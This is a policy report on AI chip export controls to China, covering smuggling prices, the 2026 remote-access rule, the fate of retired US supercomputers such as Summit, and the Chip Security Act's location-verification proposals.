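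At that price, the chips also made sense as an investment. If each chip rented for $1.35 an hour, the American rate in December 2025, and cost 40 cents an hour to run, eight A100s would earn back their $82,000 price in about 15 months if rented constantly, or in almost three years if rented 60% of the time. Chinese rents may well have been higher.

Still, some of the tripling must reflect a smaller supply of A100s rather than buyers switching from new chips to old ones. A100s need a licence too, so a crackdown that stops B300s at the border also stops used A100s. The $82,000 figure is also the top of the range, and a typical sale may have been well below it.

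### November 2026: a server for $3.4 million

The price of a B300 server in China rose about sixfold in a year.

| Date | Price of a B300 server in China |
|---|---|
| About December 2025 | 4 million yuan, or about $550,000 |
| April 2026 | almost $1 million |
| June 2026 | more than 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million |
| 26 November 2026 | up to $3.4 million |
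| 3 December 2026 | $3 million |

Dealers gave the Financial Times the first price, and the April and June prices come from 快科技. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave the 9 November price, and Ferreira and 方 gave the last two. Sellers quote different prices, so the gap between $3 million and $3.4 million probably means little.

Ferreira put the top price at five to six times the US price, which implies that the server cost $570,000 to $680,000 in the United States. In June the ratio had been less than three. The US remote-access rule, announced in mid-November, can explain only the last part of the rise, because the price had reached $2.8 million a week earlier. 快科技 attributed the earlier increase, up to June, to US action against indirect shipments.

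These prices suggest that old chips are not a full substitute for new ones. The $3.4 million paid for a B300 server would have bought 41 A100 servers at June's highest price, with almost six times the 16-bit arithmetic performance in total. B300 buyers were presumably paying for features the A100 lacks, such as 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, more memory on each chip and much lower power use for the same work. For a developer training a very large model, linking thousands of A100s may be more trouble than the saving is worth.

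Another possibility is that few people paid the $3.4 million asking price. At October's American rent of $7.72 an hour per chip, a B300 server in constant use brings in about $540,000 a year, so recovering the price would take more than six years, before electricity. President Trump has said the United States might let China buy Blackwell chips within two or three years, once newer hardware is out. A buyer in November was therefore paying mainly to have the chips sooner, and would need a very profitable use for them in the meantime.

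Dealers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had sold out and that anyone who needed chips at once had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s, according to 方. Buyers pay a very large premium for new chips and turn to older ones when the new ones run out. The premium shows that denying China new chips slows some work. But it also gives A100s, H100s and H200s a second market, where their value rises with each crackdown.

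### Chinese companies outside China

Some Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips through a subsidiary abroad instead of smuggling them, and many more could rent them from a foreign data centre.

The 2023 rule required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but in May 2025 it became unclear whether that requirement still applied. That month, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the subsidiary requirement, so exporters could read the announcement as suspending both.

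BIS ended a year of uncertainty on 31 May 2026 with guidance confirming that the requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) quotes an agency spokesperson as saying that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Reuters had asked whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had used the uncertainty to obtain Blackwell chips without a licence. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips were exported this way, and that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using or servicing chips they already had. Any Chinese companies that obtained chips this way can therefore keep using them until they fail.

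### The remote-access rule

Renting computing power was still legal in most cases until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 42 servers with eight B200s each.

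The rule covers AI chips in both tiers of the 2023 controls and the servers that contain them. Old A100s therefore count in full towards the total, but V100s don't count because they fall below both tiers.

These customers are companies that are based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. Indirect access counts too, so a data centre can't avoid the rule by renting to an intermediary that serves a Chinese company. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. That exemption could be hard to police, since chips that rank videos can usually train other models.

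Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, which may worry operators more than the deadline.

A separate part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, requires a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

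### Thousands of B300s for sale

Within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300s, according to three people who spoke to CNBC (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Two of them, including Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said the rule directly caused the surge, and one seller had told GPU Mart the same. The chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, so some may never have been used.

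Three people's impressions, one of them from a business that profits from resale, don't establish how large the surge was, but other reports from the same days are consistent with a surge. Data centres in Asia were trying to rent their capacity to American customers, according to the chief executive of the firm Liquid Compute, quoted in Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026). The rent for a B300 fell by about 7% in the United States from October to late November, but rose by almost 10% in China in the second half of November, according to 方.

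Some chip sellers went further than the rule required. BIS allows a data centre to serve Chinese companies below the threshold, or above it with a licence. But Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers told cloud companies they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms. Less than three weeks earlier, Downing had reported that Nvidia would make its cloud partners keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese.

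For the government, the surge is partly a success, since computing power intended for Chinese companies is now on offer to others. But it also means that the original buyers for thousands of new chips are gone while dealers in China charge five to six times the American price. A thousand B300s fill 125 servers, which would sell for $75 million in America, at about $600,000 each, and $425 million in China, at $3.4 million each. Most owners will no doubt sell legally, and some have long-term relationships with Nvidia to protect. Still, the rule has increased both the supply of chips for sale and the reward for selling them illegally.

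Large Chinese companies may need fewer smuggled chips in the future. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report cited by 方.

### How many chips

Nobody records smuggled chips, so estimates start from reported deals, sellers' claims and court cases, then adjust for undetected deals. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

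If all 140,000 smuggled chips in the median estimate had been H100s, their combined 16-bit speed would have been about half that of the 1.9 million H20s and similar chips that CSIS expected China to receive legally over two years. At the bottom of the range, the smuggled chips would have added less than 4% to that legal supply.

Gamers Nexus calls the market "worth billions of dollars a year" but gives no calculation. A dollar figure is a poor guide to the number of chips unless the mix of chips is known. At June 2026 prices, a billion dollars would have bought about 7,300 B300s or 98,000 A100s. Prices have also changed so much that the market could have grown in value while the number of chips fell. One B300 server in November 2026 cost as much as six had a year earlier.

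When one Chinese company sells A100s to another, the sale adds to the market's turnover but not to China's computing power. This is also true of resold chips that entered China legally before October 2022. Any estimate based on turnover will therefore count some chips more than once, and the error grows as the chips age and change hands more often. An estimate based on prosecutions will be too low, because it includes only the smugglers who were caught.

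The useful figure for a government is the number of working chips in China, however they got there. Neither kind of estimate measures this directly, and adding up the known cases gives only a minimum.

### The second and third sale

American export controls continue to apply to a chip after its first sale. A licence may be required when a chip leaves the United States, when it moves from one foreign country to another, and when its owner or use changes within a country. Whoever makes the transfer must obtain any licence required. Under the November rule, this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster explains. It also applies when the chip is built into a foreign-made server, however small the American share of the server's value.

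Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys B200s for European customers, and two years later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. It then needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. If it sells the chips to a Malaysian dealer instead, that sale generally needs a licence too, because the rule covers transfers within the five named countries. If the dealer then sells them to a company with a Chinese parent, that sale needs another licence.

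The formal duties hardly weaken from one sale to the next, but each sale leaves the government with less information and less power over the seller. Nvidia and its main distributors know their customers, keep records and would suffer badly from losing the right to export. A data centre that wants more American chips also has reason to be careful, because "future export restrictions" would hurt it. That threat matters much less to a company that is closing down or selling off its last A100s.

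Much of the November rule applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. BIS expects companies to investigate who owns and controls their customers. A distributor with a compliance department can do that, but a small dealer who buys mixed lots of used servers may have no idea who will run them after the next sale, and prosecutors would have to prove that the dealer knew.

American officials can do very little inside China, and dealers there have little reason to fear them. According to Stan, one vendor in Shenzhen told a reporter that Russians and Iranians were among the customers. Nvidia can put some pressure on the owner of a new B300 by refusing support, but an independent shop can keep an old A100 running.

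These problems are worse for older chips, which have had more time to pass through several owners. Older chips are also worth less, so investigators recover less value per case for the same effort. One B300 server at November's top price is worth as much as 41 A100 servers, although the A100 servers together do far more 16-bit arithmetic.

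## What happens to retired supercomputers and data-centre chips

Chips also change hands when an owner retires a whole machine. Private companies say little about this, but public laboratories have documented the retirement of three large American supercomputers, Titan, Summit and Cheyenne. All three still worked when their owners switched them off.

### Why laboratories retired working machines

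The Titan supercomputer ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20 chips, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019). The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which ran Titan, describes its disposal in *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020). Titan was still the twelfth most powerful computer in the world when it shut down, but the laboratory needed the hall for Frontier, which it expected to be 50 times as fast.

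No other institution took Titan over, mainly because few could house it. It needed three separate cooling systems and an average of four to six megawatts of power. Taking only part of it made no sense either, because one cabinet of new equipment could probably replace five of Titan's, according to the data centre's manager, Paul Abston.

Summit, with 27,648 V100s, began operating at Oak Ridge in 2018 and was due to shut down at the end of 2023, when Frontier was already running. The laboratory kept it for another year because, according to OLCF's *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement* (2024), it was still the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the United States, scientists still wanted to use it, and nobody needed the space until after 2024. OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) reports that the laboratory also replaced the failing storage system for the extra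 year.

The Summit supercomputer shut down on 15 November 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Summit supercomputer gets virtual farewell on Zoom* (2024) reported that all but 27 of Summit's servers were busy just before the shutdown. It also reported that Frontier delivers more than eight times Summit's performance for a little over twice the power.

The supercomputer Cheyenne served weather and climate researchers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Wyoming for seven years, until December 2023 (Hosansky 2024, *An extraordinary success*). NCAR had expected to open Cheyenne's successor early in 2022. Supply problems delayed the hardware until December 2022, so NCAR kept Cheyenne running (NCAR, *NWSC-3 RFP*).

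The retirement dates therefore depended more on the next machine and the building than on wear. Summit retired about a year later than originally planned, and Cheyenne more than a year later.

### Where the parts went

Titan's manufacturer, Cray, reclaimed it through a take-back programme. Eight Cray workers spent 23 days loading it for transport to Regency Technologies, a recycling firm in Dallas. The firm took the cabinets apart by hand, shredded the circuit boards and processors, and sold the gold and platinum to refiners. According to OLCF, only the memory was sold for reuse. The Nvidia chips were in custom packaging, and removing them would have cost more than they were worth.

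Some of those chips were not shredded because Cray sent them to another large machine as spares. OLCF is unusually open about what happened to its chips, but it does not report how many became spares.

The US government auctioned the Cheyenne supercomputer in May 2024 for $480,085 to an unnamed buyer, who had to hire professional movers for the 47-ton machine (Cowboy State Daily's *47-Ton Cheyenne Supercomputer Sold To Mystery Buyer For $480,000* (2024)). The buyer probably wanted the parts. Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid* put the online resale price of its 8,064 Intel Xeon processors at about $50 each and of its 4,890 memory modules at about $65 each. Those parts would bring in about $720,000 if they all worked, leaving about $240,000 for moving, dismantling and profit. According to heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned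 off for 480,000 US dollars*, Cheyenne would probably never run again.

Cheyenne had no AI chips, so its sale hardly matters for AI. By CSET's method for server processors, each Xeon has a TPP of about 42, and all 8,064 together have about the same TPP as 21 H100s. The sale is still a useful precedent because the public learned the price but not the buyer's identity.

The least is known about what happened to Summit's chips, which were the most useful for AI. Abraham, Abston and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment*, report that staff cut off Summit's power and water, and that a contractor helped the facility shred 42,000 storage drives during the year. There seems to be no public account of where Summit's 27,648 V100 chips went. They would have been easier to resell than Titan's chips, because they came on a standard Nvidia module that other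 manufacturers' servers also used.

### What Summit could have trained

Each V100 performs up to 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a peak for the whole machine of:

27,648 × 125 trillion = 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s

That is about 3,500 H100-equivalents. The figure in NVIDIA's *Introducing the World's Most Powerful Supercomputer* is slightly lower, at 3.3 × 10^18. If the chips averaged 30% of peak speed, Summit would reach the EU's training threshold in about 112 days:

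10^25 ÷ (0.3 × 3.46 × 10^18) = 9.6 million seconds

Summit, which its owner had already planned to scrap, could thus, on paper, have trained a model that the EU presumes to have systemic risk. But it had only 3.5% of the speed at which the 2023 US executive order required owners to report a cluster, and it would have needed about three years to reach the US training threshold of 10^26 operations.

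The 30% assumption has some support. *Exascale Deep Learning to Accelerate Cancer Research* (2019) measured 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 27,510 of Summit's chips, or 38% of peak, which would shorten the run to 88 days. However, the software in that test was searching for good designs among many small neural networks, so the chips exchanged little data, whereas training a single large model requires constant communication between them.

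The table compares Summit with an H100 cluster of the same speed. The V100's memory size and Summit's network speed come from *Highly-scalable, physics-informed GANs for learning solutions of stochastic PDEs* (2019). The H100 figures assume the usual configuration, in which each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and its own 50-gigabyte-per-second network port.

| Measure | Summit | 3,500 H100s |
|---|---|---|
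| Chips | 27,648 | 3,500 |
| Memory per chip, GB | 16 | 80 |
| Total chip memory, TB | 442 | 280 |
| Total memory bandwidth, TB/s | 25,000 | 11,700 |
| Network speed per chip, GB/s | 3.8 | 50 |
| Power, megawatts | about 10 | about 5 |

Summit has more memory in total and twice the bandwidth, but each of its chips has less of both. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 1.1 terabytes during training, using the common figure of 16 bytes per parameter. Holding it takes at least 70 V100s but only 14 H100s, so the V100s have to exchange more data. They also exchange it more slowly, since a V100 has an eighth of an H100's arithmetic speed but only a thirteenth of its network speed.

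Electricity costs are less of an obstacle than they seem. Running Summit for 112 days would use about 27 million kilowatt-hours, or $2.7 million worth at ten cents each. The H100s would use half as much, but renting them for the same run would cost about $20 million at December 2025 prices. A second owner would have more trouble finding a building with ten megawatts of spare capacity.

Software caused the most trouble in practice. *RedPajama* (2024), a paper on a set of open training data, describes the problems met in training language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on Summit. The V100 can't process bf16, a 16-bit number format whose wide range keeps modern training runs stable. PyTorch, the standard software library for AI, had stopped officially supporting Summit's IBM processors several versions earlier. Each server had six V100s, which made it awkward to divide up a model.

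They succeeded anyway, though on a small scale. The larger model was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10^22 operations, less than half a percent of the EU threshold. A run 240 times that size, enough to reach the threshold, would surely have met problems that theirs did not, so 112 days is best read as a minimum. But two of the three software problems came from Summit's servers. A buyer who moved the V100s into ordinary servers would face only the third, the missing number format.

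### Selling V100s abroad

The V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, which puts it below both tiers of the 2023 US export rule. An exporter can therefore generally sell it to a civilian buyer in China without a licence or a notification. If the chip had the same performance but an area under 625 square millimetres, instead of 815, the sale would require a notification.

Exporters still need a licence to send almost any American chip to a blacklisted company or to most military users in China. The October 2022 rule also covers ordinary chips if the exporter knows they are meant for a Chinese supercomputer of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision. Summit had 200 petaflops, so the rule would require a licence to rebuild half of it in China, but not to supply a company there with a few thousand V100s for AI.

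V100s also fall outside BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, although Summit's V100s have a combined TPP of 55 million, more than four times the rule's threshold.

Export controls cover the A100, so Summit's chips were among the last of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips that an owner could retire and freely sell to China.

### How private owners dispose of chips

Companies have four main ways to dispose of a chip they no longer want for its current use. Each leaves a record, but that record is almost always private.

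| Route | Usual record | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse elsewhere in the company | Asset register | Owner |
| Return to the manufacturer | Removal plan, shipping lists | Owner and manufacturer |
| Resale through a disposal firm | Inventory, data-wiping certificates, invoices | Owner, disposal firm and buyer |
| Shredding | Certificate of destruction, weight of scrap | Owner and recycler |

Owners first reuse old chips that can still earn money. Reuse leaves the least evidence for an outsider to find, while resale leaves more records. *AI Compresses the Data Center Hardware Lifecycle*, a sponsored article in Data Center Frontier, describes how disposal firms remove the equipment, wipe or destroy the data, test what remains, sell what works and recycle the rest. It advises operators to record which drives came out of each server, so that they can establish what happened to every part that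 held data.

That advice shows that the records are meant to protect data. An AI chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the most expensive part of the server is also one of the least important for data protection. A firm can therefore have a record of every drive but no record of the chips beyond a line on an invoice.

A manufacturer can also lose track of a chip when its owner resells it. Nvidia's support contracts for data-centre systems belong to the original buyer and end when the system changes hands, according to *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*, an online legal guide. Nvidia might then hear of the new owner only if that owner asks for support.

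### What the law asks about

American law on retired hardware deals mainly with data and waste. Federal agencies and many companies follow guidelines on wiping or destroying storage devices from NIST, the federal standards agency. The law also requires financial firms to dispose of customer data properly.

Breaching that duty cost the bank Morgan Stanley $155 million in fines and settlements, according to the legal guide. In 2016 the bank closed two data centres and, to save about $100,000, hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data. The movers sold the equipment through intermediaries, and some drives turned up on an internet auction site with customers' details still on them. If the drives had been blank, however, the bank could have lost track of all 4,900 devices without breaking these rules.

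Waste law comes closer to a tracking system. The owner of hazardous waste must document its journey to a licensed facility and stays liable for it afterwards. But shredded circuit boards sent for recycling are exempt if the recycler stores them safely and has removed parts such as batteries and mercury switches. A working chip sold for further use isn't waste, so these rules don't apply to it.

Exporters must keep records for five years and declare most high-value shipments to customs. But no general rule seems to require owners to tell the government when they sell, move or scrap AI chips inside the United States.

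### How much this matters now, and when it will matter more

For the moment the gap is small, because owners have retired few recent chips. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If those were H100s, all of Summit has only 2.5% of their combined computing power. Owners also have little reason to retire newer chips. The legal guide cites reports that refurbished H100s about two years old sold for 80% to 90% of the new price in late 2025, and that CoreWeave rented out H100s from expiring contracts again at 95% of the original rate. According to the same guide, AI companies now replace their hardware every 18 to 36 months, but those prices suggest that owners rarely retire a chip when they replace it in its first use.

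Large numbers of Hopper chips will probably reach disposal firms between 2028 and 2031. Most H100s went into service from 2023 onwards, so the big cloud companies' six-year depreciation period would run until at least 2029. Amazon cut its period to five years in January 2025 because of AI hardware, and Meta uses five and a half. The three public supercomputers lasted six or seven years. A power shortage could bring disposal forward, and another chip shortage could delay it.

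The quantities will then be much larger. If owners retired a million Hopper chips and lost track of 1% of them, the missing 10,000 would together have almost three times Summit's computing speed. Hopper chips are also more likely to survive than Titan's were, because most sit in standard eight-chip servers that many data centres can house without a national laboratory's cooling plant. Many Blackwell chips came in liquid-cooled racks of 72, which will be harder to rehouse and may more often end up as scrap.

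Disposal firms could record the serial numbers of AI chips as carefully as they already record drives, at little extra cost. A government that wants this would need a rule in place before the Hopper servers reach these firms, which these dates suggest will happen in about two years.

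## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips are

Once an AI chip leaves the United States, the government has no routine way of finding out where it is. The Chip Security Act would require a routine way to locate chips that companies export, or resell abroad, after it takes effect. In early December 2026, Congress was about to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Within a few years, the Act would cover most of the computing power outside the United States, but many older chips would remain exempt for as long as they worked.

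### From the 2025 bill to the defence bill

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of them, Democrat Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, had earlier described to Reuters a stricter plan that would also have stopped chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed.

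Later versions dropped that idea and gave companies more time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) marks the changes made in the first two months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version 42–0 in March 2026. In June, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a longer text to the House defence bill.

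| | Original bill, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | Proposed amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a check must establish | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern |
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Feasibility report beforehand | No | No | Within 210 days |
| Duty to report diversion | Yes | Yes | Only if Commerce chooses |

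The June text covers data-centre chips in both tiers of the 2023 export rule, including the A100 but not the V100, and the servers that contain them. It excludes gaming cards and central processors, so the Intel Xeons that crossed the 2023 thresholds would not need checks.

To check where a chip is, the Commerce Department could accept a regular audit or inventory at the approved site, or a timed signal between the chip and a server at a known place. It could also accept a company's certificate that it can account for all its chips, if the company is American or Commerce considers it reliable. Commerce could approve other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

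Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, as they do at nuclear sites. The objection is sound, but Commerce could address it by providing for surprise visits in its own rule, since the bill does not forbid them.

Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the feasibility report will be due in July 2027, a proposed rule in September and the requirement itself in December. Commerce will then have until December 2028 to study improvements, and up to two more years to require them. By then the H100 will be eight years old. The first checks can use only techniques that were feasible when the bill became law, so they will be a year out of date when they start.

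The duty to report diversion has changed more than the table shows. The 2025 texts required anyone with a licence or other export authorisation to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The duty applied to nobody else, and a chip's third owner may not have an authorisation. The June text lets Commerce require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. That could catch more cases because it doesn't depend on somebody hearing about the diversion, but Commerce could also decide not to require any reports.

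On 4 December Faisal reported that congressional leaders could publish the combined defence bill within days. Its wording may differ from the June text.

### How a timed signal limits distance

The most technical of the checks uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes Foster's version, in which data centres confirm that a chip is present by sending it a cryptographic challenge. With a timer added, the method has five steps:

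1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip and records a matching public key.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number, and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key. Nobody could have signed the number in advance, so a valid signature means that this chip has just answered.
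5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signal has to travel both ways, so the time is divided by two:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server (300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2). In optical fibre, light travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum distance to 1,000 kilometres. The shorter limit is valid only if the whole connection is fibre, so a regulator who wants certainty has to use 1,500 kilometres.

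Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and the mainland is further. A valid reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out both. The chip could still be outside Singapore, because most of Malaysia and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within range.

The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. If signing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds and network equipment took another 2, the signal spent only 4 milliseconds travelling, and the chip was within 400 kilometres by fibre. But the server can't confirm how the time was divided, so it has to count all 10 milliseconds as travel time. It can improve the estimate by sending several challenges and using the fastest reply, or by combining results from servers in different places.

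A slow reply says very little about where a chip is. If a reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 9,000 kilometres away, but the delay may also come from a busy network. The method can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but it can't prove that a chip is in China.

The location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light covers that distance and back through fibre in a third of a millisecond, so this accuracy requires a server close to the data centre. The check can easily distinguish Malaysia from China but not one company in Shenzhen from another, so it would not confirm that an H200 sold under the January 2026 rule was still with its licensed buyer.

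A timed signal also doesn't identify who is using the chip. B300s that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every check, which is why BIS needed a separate rule on remote access. Each reply is evidence of the chip's location only at the moment the chip sent it.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. The software is free and open source, and it can verify a chip's integrity cryptographically (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

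On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it, but gave no start date. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the records feed audits by BIS, and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia may be able to enforce the requirement by withholding official partner status. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must reportedly join the monitoring programme to qualify, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

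The announcement came just before Congress questioned Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated as chief executive a week earlier. Huang had once said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that supports the bill. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

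The software could be in use before the Chip Security Act takes effect, and it could cover chips that a neocloud bought years ago. So far it covers only about 100,000 chips, equal to 1% of the AI chips that manufacturers shipped in 2025 alone. The new requirement also leaves out universities, second-hand dealers and companies that own chips for their own use. Because it makes Nvidia a source of evidence about whether its own sales were legal, BIS would need to check some of the records independently.

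### Objections from industry and from China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers apparently disagreed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays Foster's account that the company's representatives said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But the Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and the company would be unlikely to require its customers to use software that didn't work.

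Trade associations also wanted someone to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law required it. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test the checks at that scale without deploying them. It points out that prototypes already run on H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that Alphabet uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft. These examples counter the claim that the checks are infeasible, but they don't show how often the checks would raise a false alarm across millions of chips in buildings that Alphabet doesn't run. A gradual start would therefore be wise.

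The cost depends on the kind of check. Chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding a location signal should be cheap. Audits are expensive, and their cost depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. An inspector can count 50,000 new chips in one building far more cheaply than 50 lots of 1,000 old ones in 50 buildings. Checks may also delay honest buyers. A vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that BIS's new remote-access rule had added compliance requirements for customers who had already passed screening. The company would still gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

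Software that answers messages from outside can also give attackers a new way in. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and it requires Commerce to look for new vulnerabilities when studying improvements. The July 2025 draft lacked the word "meaningfully", so the newer wording allows somewhat more risk. Data centres that keep their chips offline could use audits instead.

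Besides hackers, foreign customers may worry that a chip that reports to American servers might also take commands from them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* interpreted a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June text offers weaker protection. It doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but it leaves the department's other powers unchanged. Supporters can offer buyers the prospect of looser export rules in return, because the text calls for Commerce to recommend them for chips with location checks. Commerce could also waive the requirements if too many customers turned to foreign chips without checks.

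China has acted on this suspicion more than any other country. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors or kill switches. A back door gives an outsider secret access to a chip, whereas a timed signal only requires the chip to sign a number. Still, a buyer can't easily confirm that the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, does nothing else. Publishing Fleet Intelligence's code lets customers check only the software they install themselves. The suspicion also suits Beijing's policy of moving Chinese companies to Chinese chips, so better technical assurances might not end it.

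### Which old chips can answer

A timed signal needs a secret key that even the chip's owner can't copy. Nvidia built such keys into the H100, along with a way for outsiders to verify them, so that customers could process confidential data on rented chips. The A100 came out before this feature. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia would offer its location feature first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features than the two previous generations, and was looking at options for the older chips.

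| Chip | Covered if exported? | Suitable key? | Most likely check |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | No | No | None |
| A100 | Yes | Apparently not | Audit or certificate |
| H100, H200 | Yes | Yes | Timed signal, after a software update |
| B200 and newer | Yes | Yes | Timed signal |

An A100's server may have its own security chip that could sign the challenge, but the reply would show only where the server was, not whether the A100s were still inside it. A certificate is the simplest way for a large American cloud company to cover its A100s abroad, while audits are probably the only choice for a small foreign owner.

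The H100 prototypes suggest that a software update could add the signal to Hopper chips already in use. The bill would allow this, since it doesn't require physical changes to hardware. But the requirement applies only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so an owner in Malaysia who keeps its H100s for ten years would never have to install the update. The June text does let Commerce verify the location of chips already exported and record who uses them. That power may cover such an owner, but BIS would need the host country's cooperation to use it.

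Many owners would install the update anyway, to stay on good terms with Nvidia or to have a location record to show investigators. Owners of smuggled chips would not, but voluntary tracking would still reduce the number of chips that investigators have to look for. If there were a million Hopper chips abroad and 95% of them reported their location, investigators could concentrate on the other 50,000.

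### Resale, repair and silence

Resale can bring an old chip under the act. If a Malaysian data centre sold its A100s to a local dealer, the chips would need a location check, whereas under a cluster threshold such a sale can end oversight of them. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so an American cloud company could sell H100s to an American dealer without a check. The requirement would begin when the dealer exported them.

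However, selling a chip can also end the existing check on it. An American company's certificate is valid only while the company controls the chips. If Amazon sold A100s from a foreign data centre to a local firm, the new owner would have to arrange audits or find someone else Commerce trusts. The sale would therefore remove the cheapest check and also make the chips harder to follow.

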